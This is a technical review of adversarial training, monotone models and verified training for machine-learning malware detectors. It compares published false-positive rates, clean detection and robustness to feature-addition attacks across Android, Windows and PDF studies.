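The 2020 study shows a similar range of outcomes within one dataset. Plain adversarial training detected 61% of malware altered with BCA, at an FPR of 1.78%. Li and colleagues then added a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore a disturbed feature vector. The combination detected 82% under the same attack with a slightly lower FPR of 1.69%, at least in one training run. Averaging five such models raised detection to 92% and the FPR to 2.46%, adding about 65 false alarms.

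### Studies that leave out the false-positive rate

Some early results cited in discussions of adversarial training do not clearly show its effect on false alarms. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues trained finished Drebin networks for one more epoch with 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. With 100 samples and 30% malware in each batch, the share of detected malware that could evade the network fell from 73% to 67%. With 250 samples, it rose to 79%, higher than for the original network.

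Even the improvement is doubtful, because the paper's main results give an evasion rate of 63%, not 73%, for a network with the same design and the same share of malware. Measured against 63%, retraining would have increased evasion. The retraining chart shows the evasion rate, the number of added features and the false-negative rate, but not the false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether retraining raised it. The experiment is also a poor guide to current practice, since later methods generate new altered samples throughout training and are far more effective.

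*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared four defences against a dozen attacks. Only adversarial training with dFGSM worked well. It reduced evasion by the addition-only JSMA attack from 100% to 27.5%, and also reduced the share of unaltered malware that the network missed from 11.7% to 2.7%.

The paper doesn't report the FPR after training, so the lower miss rate may have come with more false positives; a detector that flagged every program would miss no malware. The figures match the smaller of the paper's two datasets, which has 398 apps described by 330 permissions. Its test set contains only about 50 malicious apps, so one app changes the miss rate by about two percentage points. The paper also gives two values for the baseline's miss rate on this dataset, 4% and 12%, and the difference between them is almost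 as large as the claimed improvement.

In *Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning*, Dillon (2020) simulated an attacker who hides malware inside a useful app. He used 89,678 Android apps and about 43,000 features covering intents, permissions and API calls. He copied features from randomly chosen legitimate apps into the malware, rather than searching for the most damaging additions. With API features alone, the share of missed malware rose from 3% to 55%.

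Dillon then trained a network on malware altered in the same way, with new random additions in every epoch. With all three types of feature, it came close to the baseline's accuracy on unaltered apps. Intents or permissions alone gave much weaker protection. Dillon shows the FPR only in a bar chart, but he writes that the baseline's FPR was one or two percent worse on the altered test set. This is odd, because altering the malware shouldn't change the verdicts on legitimate apps. Perhaps the two test sets contained different legitimate apps, or some legitimate apps were altered by mistake. Either would make small differences in the chart hard to interpret.

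Feature addition is a realistic threat. In the 2020 Drebin experiment, imitating a single legitimate app reduced the undefended network's detection rate from 97% to 54%, close to the damage Dillon found. In Podschwadt and Takabi's tests, switching on features at random had almost no effect. Features from the same legitimate app seem to do much more harm than unrelated ones, although the experiments used different datasets.

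### Fewer false alarms after training

One study reports that adversarial training improved accuracy on both benign programs and unaltered malware. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes work at McAfee with a commercial detector that uses 491 API calls recorded while a program runs. After adversarial training, the FPR fell from 3.6% to 0.5% according to the paper's table, or 0.2% according to its text. Detection of unaltered malware rose slightly, from 88.3% to 88.8%, and detection of altered malware rose from 30% to 93%.

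The data changed along with the training method, which may explain the lower FPR. The researchers removed duplicates, added some malware from the test collection to the training set, and added legitimate programs to balance it. The original training data came from McAfee's laboratory and the test data from VirusTotal, so the new detector could have learned what VirusTotal's files look like. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the baseline's FPR was measured on the same 5,090 legitimate programs as the new detector's. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have needed to retrain the baseline on the new data without the altered malware.

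The features may also explain this result. They are scaled counts of calls rather than bits, so an attacker can increase a call's value slightly instead of switching it fully on. Huang and colleagues measured the distances between groups of programs and found that the altered malware was farther from legitimate programs than the original malware was. Training on such samples should therefore do little to make a model flag legitimate software. An attack that imitates legitimate apps, by contrast, moves malware closer to them.

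The robustness figure is also easier to achieve than those in the Android studies, because the altered test samples came from an attack on a substitute model and the training set included samples from the same attack. The researchers did not report a new attack on the hardened detector, and they call defence against an adaptive attacker an open challenge.

Li and colleagues also found a lower FPR in their 2020 Drebin study when they tested what they call adversarial regularization. This method makes small changes to both malware and legitimate apps during training and doesn't require the changed programs to work. False alarms fell from 27 to 16, while missed malware rose from 42 to 54. The result fits the view that altering only malware pushes a model towards flagging more programs. But the network trained this way detected only 17% of malware altered with BCA, compared with 61% after ordinary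 adversarial training.

BGA training on Windows files therefore remains the best evidence that a binary-feature detector can gain some robustness without losing clean performance. This evidence calls for caution because the baseline was weak. It already flagged 8.2% of legitimate files, so a model could learn a good deal about altered malware without flagging more. Nobody has shown the same result for a baseline with an FPR of 0.1%.

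### The results together

Each cell in the last three columns gives the baseline's result first, then the result after adversarial training. The last column uses the BCA attack for the 2020 and 2023 Android studies and the worst of five attacks for the 2018 Windows study.

| Study and training | Features | Changes allowed in training | FPR | Unaltered malware missed | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
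| Grosse and colleagues, 2016, retraining with 100 samples | 545,333 Android bits | Addition | 1.3%, not reported | 9.7%, chart only | 27%, 33% |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018, dFGSM | 22,761 Windows bits | Addition | 8.2%, 9.6% | 8.1%, 6.4% | 0.3%, 0.8% |
| Same, rFGSM | Same | Addition | 8.2%, 11.8% | 8.1%, 5.7% | 0.3%, 65.0% |
| Same, BGA | Same | Addition | 8.2%, 8.2% | 8.1%, 7.6% | 0.3%, 31.6% |
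| Same, BCA | Same | Addition | 8.2%, 9.1% | 8.1%, 7.6% | 0.3%, 0.5% |
| Same, Grosse method | Same | Addition | 8.2%, 4.3% | 8.1%, 14.0% | 0.3%, 30.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | 491 scaled API counts | Addition | 3.6%, 0.5% | 11.7%, 11.2% | 30%, 93% |
| Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019, dFGSM | 330 permission bits | Addition | 0%, not reported | 11.7%, 2.7% | 0%, 72.5% (JSMA) |
| Dillon, 2020, random additions | About 43,000 Android bits | Addition | Chart only | 3% with API features, chart only | 45% with API features, chart only |
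| Li and colleagues, 2020, adversarial training | 10,000 Drebin bits | Addition and removal | 0.32%, 1.78% | 3.7%, 3.2% | 0%, 61% |
| Same, with autoencoder | Same | Addition and removal | 0.32%, 1.69% | 3.7%, 3.2% | 0%, 82% |
| Same, ensemble of five | Same | Addition and removal | 0.32%, 2.46% | 3.7%, 2.5% | 0%, 92% |
| Same, adversarial regularization | Same | Small changes to both classes | 0.32%, 0.19% | 3.7%, 4.7% | 0%, 17% |
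| Li and colleagues, 2023, Drebin, rFGSM | 10,000 Android bits | Addition and removal | 0.45%, 3.43% | 3.6%, 2.4% | 0%, 48% |
| Same, mixture | Same | Addition and removal | 0.45%, 3.11% | 3.6%, 1.7% | 0%, 88% |
| Same, *PAD* | Same | Addition and removal | 0.45%, 2.36% | 3.6%, 2.5% | 0%, 93% |
| Same study, Malscan, rFGSM | 10,000 Android bits | Addition and removal | 2.73%, 5.49% | 1.9%, 0.8% | 0%, 9% |
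| Same, mixture | Same | Addition and removal | 2.73%, 8.84% | 1.9%, 0.4% | 0%, 77% |
| Same, *PAD* | Same | Addition and removal | 2.73%, 8.58% | 1.9%, 0.4% | 0%, 89% |

No trained detector in the table has a reported FPR at or below 0.1%, the maximum that Nguyen and colleagues gave for production systems. None of the studies in the table compares detectors at the same FPR. Montaruli and colleagues compared detectors at an FPR of 1%, but for Python packages and an attacker who rewrites source code.

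Setting new thresholds on the old test data would only partly close the gap. The 2023 Drebin test has about 8,467 legitimate apps, so it would produce about 85 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, enough for a rough comparison, but only about eight at 0.1%.

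## Detectors designed so that added features cannot help

Adversarial training protects a detector against the altered malware that the simulated attacker finds, but a stronger attacker may find other versions that evade it. Restricting the model can completely prevent evasion by feature addition. In a monotone detector, the score never falls when a program gains a feature, so malware that the detector flags stays flagged whatever its author adds. However, the detector can't use any feature an attacker could add as evidence that a program is legitimate.

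### Why the score cannot fall

If a linear model has no negative weights, adding a feature cannot lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained such a model in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of legitimate software therefore tend to get a weight of zero.

The same restriction works in a neural network if every layer has non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An added feature then can't lower any value in the first layer, so it can't lower any value in the second, and so on up to the score. The constants added in each layer can have either sign.

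The weights must be non-negative in every layer. Fleshman and colleagues restricted every layer of their own models, but they wrongly write that a non-negative final layer is enough if its inputs are non-negative too. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) never outputs a negative number, yet adding feature 2 to a program that has feature 1 lowers its output from 1 to 0. The network also needs a single "malware" output, because a separate "legitimate" output could rise when the attacker adds features.

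Tree ensembles need a different method. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and adds up their outputs. When a tree splits on a feature, XGBoost limits the values that each branch may produce. If the limit is 0.3, for example, every leaf on the "absent" side must be at most 0.3 and every leaf on the "present" side must be at least 0.3. Adding the feature therefore cannot lower any tree's output, so it cannot lower their sum.

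The proof that addition can't evade any of these detectors takes two lines. Let *f* be the score and *t* the threshold, and write *x* ≤ *x*′ if *x*′ has every feature of *x*:

$$\text{Monotone: } x\le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$
$$\text{Flagged before addition: } f(x)>t \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')\ge f(x)>t$$

The proof holds at every threshold, no matter how many features the attacker adds or what the attacker knows. A deployer can therefore raise the threshold to meet a false-positive limit, and the detection rate after any feature addition will still be at least as high as the rate on unaltered malware.

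The guarantee requires that adding something to a program only turns features on. Drebin's bits and Windows import lists meet this condition, but the input to MalConv, the byte-level network, does not. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol, and the non-negative version learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware, probably because malicious files were shorter on average. Appending content to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Only 0.6% of the files evaded the model this way, compared with 95.4% for ordinary MalConv. But *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers have since evaded non-negative MalConv by appending bytes, and attributes this to the layer that translates each byte into a list of numbers, which no weight restriction can make monotone.

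### The evidence a monotone detector gives up

Suppose a malicious app and a legitimate messaging app differ in one feature, a call that re-authenticates the user. An ordinary linear detector with a threshold of 1.0 and these invented weights separates them:

| Feature | Weight | Malware | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads contacts | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends SMS | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Re-authenticates the user | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
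| **Score** | | **2.0** | **0.5** |

No monotone detector can flag the malware without also flagging the messaging app, because the app has all of the malware's features and so must score at least as high. The monotone detector makes this error even when nobody attacks. The ordinary detector would lose its advantage once an attacker added the call to the malware, since the two programs form a collision of the kind that limits every detector under attack.

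Large legitimate programs can be flagged as malware even without an exact collision. Suppose 30 common imports have a weight of 0.1 each. Malware with eight of them and one suspicious feature worth 1.5 scores 2.3, while a large office program with 28 of them scores 2.8. Training can shrink the common weights, but then the detector misses malware whose only visible evidence is a combination of common imports. Many of the features used most often in the monotone trees of Incer and colleagues were imports of standard Windows libraries, such as gdi32.dll and shell32.dll, which are common in legitimate programs.

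A similar risk probably exists for detectors that watch a program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a model in which each new line in the behaviour log can raise the score but never lower it. Harmless-looking activity therefore can't hide an attack, but a legitimate program that runs for days has more chances to cross the threshold.

A monotone detector can still use signs of legitimacy that attackers can't forge, if it records their absence. Incer and colleagues did this with digital signatures, setting a bit to 1 if a particular trusted company had *not* signed the file. Malware therefore starts with the bit at 1, and an attacker can't easily change it to 0. They counted a company as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 legitimate programs in the training data and no malware, and they also checked each company by hand.

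The assumption behind this does not always hold. Microsoft describes malware families, including the LockerGoga ransomware, whose developers signed their files with trusted certificates. In many such cases, the attackers got the certificates by posing as legitimate businesses. A detector that gives a signature much weight would miss some of this malware, so Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

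### Clean detection rates

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. They started from about 200,000 features and removed those that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as network addresses and header metadata. They also merged some features. For example, a program can import a function when it starts or load it later, so they recorded both as one bit. About 100,000 features remained. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

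Fleshman and colleagues trained two pairs of models on two million Windows files and tested them on 80,000. One pair used bits that record whether a file contains particular six-byte sequences, and the other was MalConv with and without the restriction. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applied the restriction to the Drebin network of Grosse and colleagues.

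| Study | Input | Ordinary model | Monotone or non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Windows bits | 74.6% detected, 0.9% FPR | 61.9% detected, 1.0% FPR |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Six-byte-sequence bits | 98.7% detected, about 8% FPR | 88.5% detected, about 8% FPR |
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv | Raw bytes, not binary features | 97.2% detected, about 9% FPR | 88.8% detected, about 9% FPR |
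| Kouzemtchenko | 545,333 Drebin bits | 93.7% detected, 0.21% FPR | 93.7% detected, 0.75% FPR |

Monotonicity and a feature set half the size both contributed to the loss of 13 percentage points in the first row. Incer and colleagues did not test an ordinary detector on the smaller set, so we don't know how much of the loss came from monotonicity alone. The loss also varied by date, from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

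Fleshman and colleagues publish precision and recall but no false-positive rates. The rates in the table are estimates that assume half the test files are malware, which fits the published accuracies to within about one point. By this estimate, the restriction lowered detection and left the FPR almost unchanged. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this suits security products, for which false alarms are worse than missed malware. But a product doesn't benefit from missing more malware if the FPR stays the same, and an FPR of 8% is far too high for deployment.

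Forbidding negative weights in Kouzemtchenko's network raised the FPR from 0.21% to 0.75%, while the share of malware missed stayed at 6.29%. The identical miss rates may be a coincidence or an error in the table. In the illustrative service that scans a million files a day, false alarms would rise from about 2,100 to 7,500. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some accuracy, but the best such network was worse than the strict one on every measure. One explanation he considered is that a later layer can greatly amplify the effect of a small negative weight.

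Monotonicity doesn't keep the false-positive rate stable over time. The monotone detector that Incer and colleagues trained on data up to March 2013 had a false-positive rate of 1.0% on the next scans, 4.6% in November and 9.1% the following February. The ordinary detector's rate rose similarly, from 0.9% to 5.7% and 9.6%. Both detectors need regular retraining and new thresholds.

### Learning which changes an attacker can make

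Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that every detector that withstands a given set of program changes is equivalent to some transformation of the features followed by a monotone function. The difficulty is finding a transformation that keeps enough information to recognise malware.

The ERDALT framework learns from example attacks which combinations of features a monotone model can safely use. Suppose an attacker replaces the call CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx. The count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, which can lower the score of a monotone model that uses the separate counts. Their sum doesn't change, so a monotone model can safely use it. ERDALT's first layer learns such weighted sums, with a penalty whenever a known attack would lower one of them, and a monotone network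 computes the score from these sums. This can protect against some removals as well as additions, but the guarantee covers only changes whose effect on the features was known during training.

Gimenez and colleagues tested two feature sets, neither of them purely binary. EMBER has thousands of features, including counts and byte histograms. The other set has 40 features, chosen because attackers can't easily lower their values. They report AUC instead of a detection rate at a stated FPR. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malware samples that none of eight automated attacks could hide from the detector.

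| Model | Features | AUC | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, not monotone | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees with adversarial training | EMBER | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

On EMBER, the monotone restriction lowered AUC by almost five points without improving robustness, because adding data to a file can lower some values in a histogram. If scores were normally distributed with equal variances, that drop would correspond to detection falling from about 67% to 39% at an FPR of 1%. ERDALT withstood the attacks much better than the monotone model at about the same AUC, but adversarial training did nearly as well with no loss of AUC.

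The attacks were fairly weak. Each had 60 seconds per sample and access only to the detector's output, and three quarters of the samples failed to evade even the undefended trees. A stronger attacker might defeat the adversarially trained trees or the random forest. An attacker could evade the monotone trees on the 40 features only by reducing the value of at least one feature, but their AUC of 76% is too low for that guarantee to be much use.

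### Spreading the weights evenly

The secure linear classifier in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* is a version of Drebin that still allows negative weights but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. An attacker who adds *k* features can lower the score by at most *k* times the size of the largest permitted negative weight. The limits also force the model to spread its evidence over many features instead of a few strong ones.

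In tests with 10,000 Drebin features, the largest weight was about 0.5 in the secure classifier and 2.5 in the ordinary one. Lowering the score by 5 therefore takes at least ten feature changes against the secure classifier, compared with two against the ordinary one. When the attacker knew the model, two changes reduced the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The secure classifier's detection rate fell that far after 15 changes.

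At the same FPR of 1%, the secure classifier detected slightly less unaltered malware than ordinary Drebin, and Fleshman and colleagues put its clean detection rate at 95%. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by weighing clean detection at this FPR against detection under simulated attack.

Tuning gave the secure classifier a tighter limit on negative weights than on positive ones. A lower limit of zero would make the model monotone, so the secure classifier lies partway between ordinary Drebin and a model with no negative weights. The simulated attacker responded to the tighter limit by mostly removing features instead of adding them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* (Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy, 2024) replaces Drebin's individual features with groups of related ones and reports up to 55% better robustness than the secure classifier against realistic attacks.

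### Verified training for PDF files

Another compromise is to guarantee that a limited set of changes cannot alter the verdict. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) does this for PDF documents, which are structured as trees with up to 42 main branches in the paper's dataset. Each of 3,514 bits records whether a document contains a particular path through the tree, such as the one to an action that runs when the file opens. One guarantee is that malware stays flagged whatever the attacker inserts into any single branch. Inserting pages can switch on up to 1,195 bits but counts as a change to one branch.

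Verified training calculates an upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes, whereas adversarial training searches for harmful ones. Verified training then reduces this bound along with the ordinary loss. If the bound is low enough for a malware sample, no permitted change can make the network classify that sample as benign. The bound usually exceeds the true worst-case loss, so the network may have to flag more files than the guarantee requires.

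The paper compares several defences on the same test set, which has 2,698 legitimate documents. The false-alarm counts below follow from the published rates.

| Detector | Accuracy | FPR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.9% | 0.07% | 2 |
| Adversarial training, five versions | over 99% | 0.07% to 0.15% | 2 to 4 |
| Verified training | 99.74% | 0.56% | 15 |
| Monotone tree ensembles | about 99% | under 2% | at most 53 |
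| Separate verdict on each branch | 99.96% | 0.07% | 2 |

Verified training raised the false-positive rate eightfold while lowering accuracy by less than 0.2 points. It also made it possible to prove that an average of 92.27% of the malware would stay detected under three kinds of permitted change. The difference between 2 and 15 false alarms is too large to be chance, but the difference between 2 and 4 could be.

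*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* kept the permitted changes small to avoid raising the FPR further. The monotone ensembles, which withstand any feature addition, had the highest FPRs in the table. They were still far more accurate than the monotone detector of Incer and colleagues, so this collection of PDFs is probably easy to classify.

The last row shows that some guarantees reduce clean performance very little. This detector examines each main branch separately and flags the document if any branch looks malicious. Adding harmless branches can't remove the malicious one, so a flagged document stays flagged, although an attacker can still insert content into the malicious branch. Within each branch, the network can use signs of legitimacy without restriction. The test produced only two false alarms, but the true FPR could still be as high as 0.27%, so the test can't show that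 the detector would meet a limit of 0.1%.

### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft added its first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, after reading the work of Incer and colleagues. They are logistic regressions, which are linear models that output a probability. When Microsoft described them, three were in use, each aimed at a different form of attack. The company says they stop attacks like one where researchers evaded a detector by appending text from a computer game to known malware.

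The monotone models found less malware overall than Defender's ordinary models, as Microsoft had expected, so Defender runs both. Another model combines their outputs into a verdict. Microsoft says one monotone model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model would have blocked.

That figure supports using a monotone model as an addition, but Microsoft says nothing about false positives. Nobody outside the company can therefore judge whether the extra detections were worth any harmless files the same model blocked. The proof also applies only to the monotone models. If added features lower an ordinary model's score, the combined score may fall too, unless the monotone model can block a file on its own.

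### Compared with adversarial training

On Drebin, a monotone network may reduce performance on clean data no more than adversarial training does. The table below uses the same rough method as before, which estimates the gap between the average scores of malware and legitimate apps from one operating point. The last column gives detection under BCA, an attack that only adds features.

| Drebin network | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, protected model | Altered malware detected |
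|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights (Kouzemtchenko) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 93.7%, guaranteed |
| Adversarial training, 2020 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 61% |
| rFGSM training, 2023 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 48% |
| Mixture of attacks, 2023 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 88% |

The adversarially trained networks also had to resist feature removal, which may have made their task harder. The studies used different feature sets and test data, so small differences between the gaps mean little. Still, there is no evidence here that adversarial training would reduce clean performance less than these designs if addition were the only threat.

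Results on Windows programs suggest the opposite. The 2018 networks of Al-Dujaili and colleagues lost almost no separation through adversarial training, whereas separation fell from about 3.0 to 2.6 for the monotone detector of Incer and colleagues and from 3.6 to 2.6 for the monotone byte-sequence model of Fleshman and colleagues. Adversarial training also reduced clean performance less on the PDF files. A deployer should therefore expect a monotone detector to lose more performance on clean data than an adversarially trained one, but should test this on the actual features.

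Whether a monotone detector is worth its lower detection rate on unaltered malware depends on how common feature addition is. If addition always defeats the ordinary detector, the detection rates of Incer and colleagues imply that the monotone detector finds more malware overall once about 17% of the malware uses the attack. At that point, the ordinary detector catches 83% of 74.6%, or 61.9%, of all malware, which is about the monotone detector's rate. If the ordinary detector still catches some altered malware, the break-even share is higher.

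These designs do not protect against feature removal. A monotone detector's score can only stay the same or fall when a feature disappears, so an attacker may evade detection just by hiding the most incriminating call. Adversarial training can include removals, as it did in Li et al.'s work on Android. Incer et al. and Fleshman et al. accept this weakness because removing features is harder for attackers than adding them.

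## Lowering the cost and deciding whether to deploy

A team that chooses adversarial training over a monotone design still has to choose several settings, and some affect clean performance far more than others. The broadest evidence comes from Bostani and colleagues, whose paper (revised November 2025) presents Rubik, a framework for varying one setting at a time. Over six months, they trained more than 1,000 Android detectors using two collections of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They compared 10,000 Drebin features with RAMDA's 379, and tested three kinds of model: a linear support vector machine (SVM, the model type used in the original Drebin), a shallow decision tree and a deep neural network.

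Two of their training attacks, PGD and JSMA, change the feature vector without checking whether any working app could have it. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, make only changes that an attacker could make to a real app. The PK-Greedy attacker knows everything about the model, while the EvadeDroid attacker sees only its verdicts. Each trained model in the table was then tested against both realistic attacks at the same perturbation bound as in training. All figures are percentages for the smaller collection.

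| Features and model | Baseline F1 | Training attack, bound | F1 after training | Robust accuracy, PK-Greedy | Robust accuracy, EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 86.1 | PGD, 100 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| | | JSMA, 100 | 82.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | | PK-Greedy, 100 | 85.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Drebin, deep network | 88.9 | PGD, 50 | 89.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| | | JSMA, 50 | 89.0 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
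| | | PK-Greedy, 50 | 89.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | 71.3 | PGD, 25 | 51.8 | 74.9 | 71.2 |
| | | PK-Greedy, 25 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 19.6 |
| RAMDA, deep network | 82.8 | JSMA, 50 | 81.5 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| | | EvadeDroid, 50 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

(The paper describes these robust accuracies as "gained from" adversarial training, so they may already exclude whatever the baseline detected.)

Bostani and colleagues report clean results only as F1, which does not show the false-positive rate (FPR). If the baseline SVM on Drebin features detects 85% of malware, an F1 of 86.1% implies an FPR of 1.4%, given the collection's mix of apps. The fall in F1 to 72.6% could then mean either that the FPR rose to 5.7% with detection unchanged, or that detection fell to 64% with the FPR unchanged.

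The deep network's steady F1 doesn't prove that its FPR stayed steady either. If its detection rate rose from 85% to 91% while its FPR doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%, its F1 would rise from 88.9% to about 89.7%, which is what the table shows for PGD. Earlier Android experiments found this pattern of fewer misses and more false alarms. The deep network is the more promising choice, but its FPR still has to be measured.

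### Perturbation bound and share of altered malware

For the linear SVM on Drebin features, the loss in F1 depends heavily on how many features PGD may change during training. With PGD altering half the malware, F1 fell further as this bound grew from 5 features to 100, while the deep network's F1 hardly changed. When Bostani and colleagues raised the bound from 100 to as much as 800, the SVM became no more robust against EvadeDroid, and the deep network improved only slightly. Training against far larger changes than attackers are likely to make therefore seems a poor reason to accept more false positives.

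They also varied the share of malware altered in training, from 10% to 100%, at a bound of 50. A larger share made the SVM more robust but lowered its F1 considerably. It often made the deep network more robust with little loss of F1. They advise starting with a small share and raising it while watching clean performance. The right share is hard to predict. When Montaruli and colleagues trained their Python-package detector, only one of the shares they tried beat the baseline.

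Some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably noise. A decision tree on RAMDA features had a robust accuracy of 58.1% at a bound of 50, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60, and it is hard to see why five more features should matter so much. Bostani and colleagues found that the F1 of identically trained models varied between runs, so they fixed the random seed. That makes a result repeatable, but several runs with different seeds are still needed to show how much it varies.

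The PGD results may also overstate the cost of defending against feature addition alone, because Rubik's version of PGD follows the one by Li and colleagues, which can remove features as well as add them.

### Realistic or unconstrained alterations

Training on realistic alterations kept the SVM's F1 on Drebin features at 85.1%, compared with 72.6% after PGD training. But its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was only 9.7%, compared with 46.1% after PGD training, and against EvadeDroid it was under 1%. Training on realistic alterations probably changed the model little, which would explain both the higher F1 and the low robust accuracy.

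The deep network benefited more from training with PK-Greedy, but the gain didn't carry over to EvadeDroid. It detected 63.6% of malware altered by PK-Greedy and only 0.3% of malware altered by EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA, which ignores what real apps can look like, raised EvadeDroid detection to 48.4%, with 59.3% detection against PK-Greedy and almost the same F1. This is the best all-round result in the table for Drebin features. A team that tested only against PK-Greedy would have chosen the PK-Greedy-trained model instead.

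Bostani and colleagues suggest that unconstrained alterations hurt clean performance by making malware overlap with legitimate apps in parts of the feature space where no real altered malware could be. They also found that training helped most when it altered the same features as the later attack, which may explain why protection was uneven. On RAMDA's 379 features, EvadeDroid's alterations overlapped well with PK-Greedy's, and training on EvadeDroid's alterations protected the deep network against both attacks.

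Realistic alterations also take longer to compute. Altering an actual app takes more than 200 seconds, whereas PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second per sample. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by computing in advance which features each possible app change affects. Even so, a single pass through the training data could take 15 hours.

### Model type and feature set

They advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the bound is small or the training attack is weak. But in the table, training with the weak attack, JSMA, lowered the SVM's F1 on Drebin features by 3.6 points and gave it almost no robustness. A team that needs a linear model may do better to limit its weights directly, although Gimenez and colleagues found that designs with built-in robustness also involve a trade-off between robustness and detection.

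The smaller feature set gives the most robust result in the table, a deep network that detects about 85% of malware under both attacks and loses only half a point of F1 from the training. But the RAMDA network started 6.1 points below the Drebin network, so a team that switches feature sets and then trains against EvadeDroid sees F1 fall from 88.9% to 82.3%. Papers that compare each trained model only with its own baseline leave out the loss from switching feature sets. A coarser feature set also produces more collisions, which no training method can undo.

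To compare training across such different starting points, Bostani and colleagues divide the gain in robust accuracy by the most that it could have been:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

Here *R*ₕ is the robust accuracy of the hardened model and *R*ᵥ that of the baseline. A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 40% to 70% both count as 50%. This is a sensible measure of how well the training worked, but the plain detection rate is more useful for deciding whether to deploy, because a detector that catches 70% of altered malware is better than one that catches 50%, regardless of their baselines.

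### Altering legitimate programs too

Adding the same features to legitimate training programs, at the same rate, keeps a harmless feature from becoming evidence of malware. Take the earlier example of a call that occurs in 2% of malware and 50% of legitimate apps, and suppose the trainer adds it to a share *q* of the programs in each class that lack it. If features are independent, the call's presence multiplies the odds of malware by

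$$\frac{0.02+0.98q}{0.50+0.50q}$$

| Share altered, *q* | Malware with the call | Legitimate apps with the call | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 51% | 75% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The multiplier never exceeds 1, so the call never counts against a legitimate app. But adding the call still helps an attacker a little below 100%, and near 100% the model can no longer use the call as evidence that an app is legitimate, which also makes it worse at separating malware from legitimate apps when programs are unaltered.

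Rubik alters only malware, so it provides no evidence about this idea. The closest experiment is the adversarial regularization that Li and colleagues tried in 2020, which altered both classes but not through matched additions of harmless features. The idea should be tested properly before anyone relies on it.

### Resetting the threshold

Raising the detection threshold is the easiest way to reduce false positives, since it needs no retraining and can meet almost any false-positive limit. However, it also lowers detection of altered malware, and published robust accuracies don't measure this loss because they usually come from the default threshold.

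The 2018 Windows network trained with rFGSM detected 65% of altered malware at an FPR of 11.8%. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with the same variance for legitimate programs, malware and altered malware. The rough effect of a higher threshold is then:

| FPR | Unaltered malware detected | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% (reported) | 94% | 65% |
| 8.2% (the baseline's) | 91% | 57% |
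| 0.1% | 37% | 6% |

Real scores may be distributed differently in the tails, and the last row is a long extrapolation. But a robust accuracy of 65% at an FPR of 11.8% is very weak evidence about robustness at 0.1%, so evaluators have to rerun the attack at the threshold the product will use.

### A production team that gave the method up

Google's experience with Magika is an example of this cost in a large service. Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes, not a binary-feature malware detector. Gmail uses it to send each attachment to the right specialised scanner, so an attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else may get the file past the PDF scanner.

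Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases without breaking the file. They then tried adversarial training at three perturbation bounds. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99% without it, 97% when training allowed changes to 10 bytes, and below 90% at 15 bytes. The training added protection only up to about the number of changed bytes it allowed, and attacks that changed more soon succeeded almost every time.

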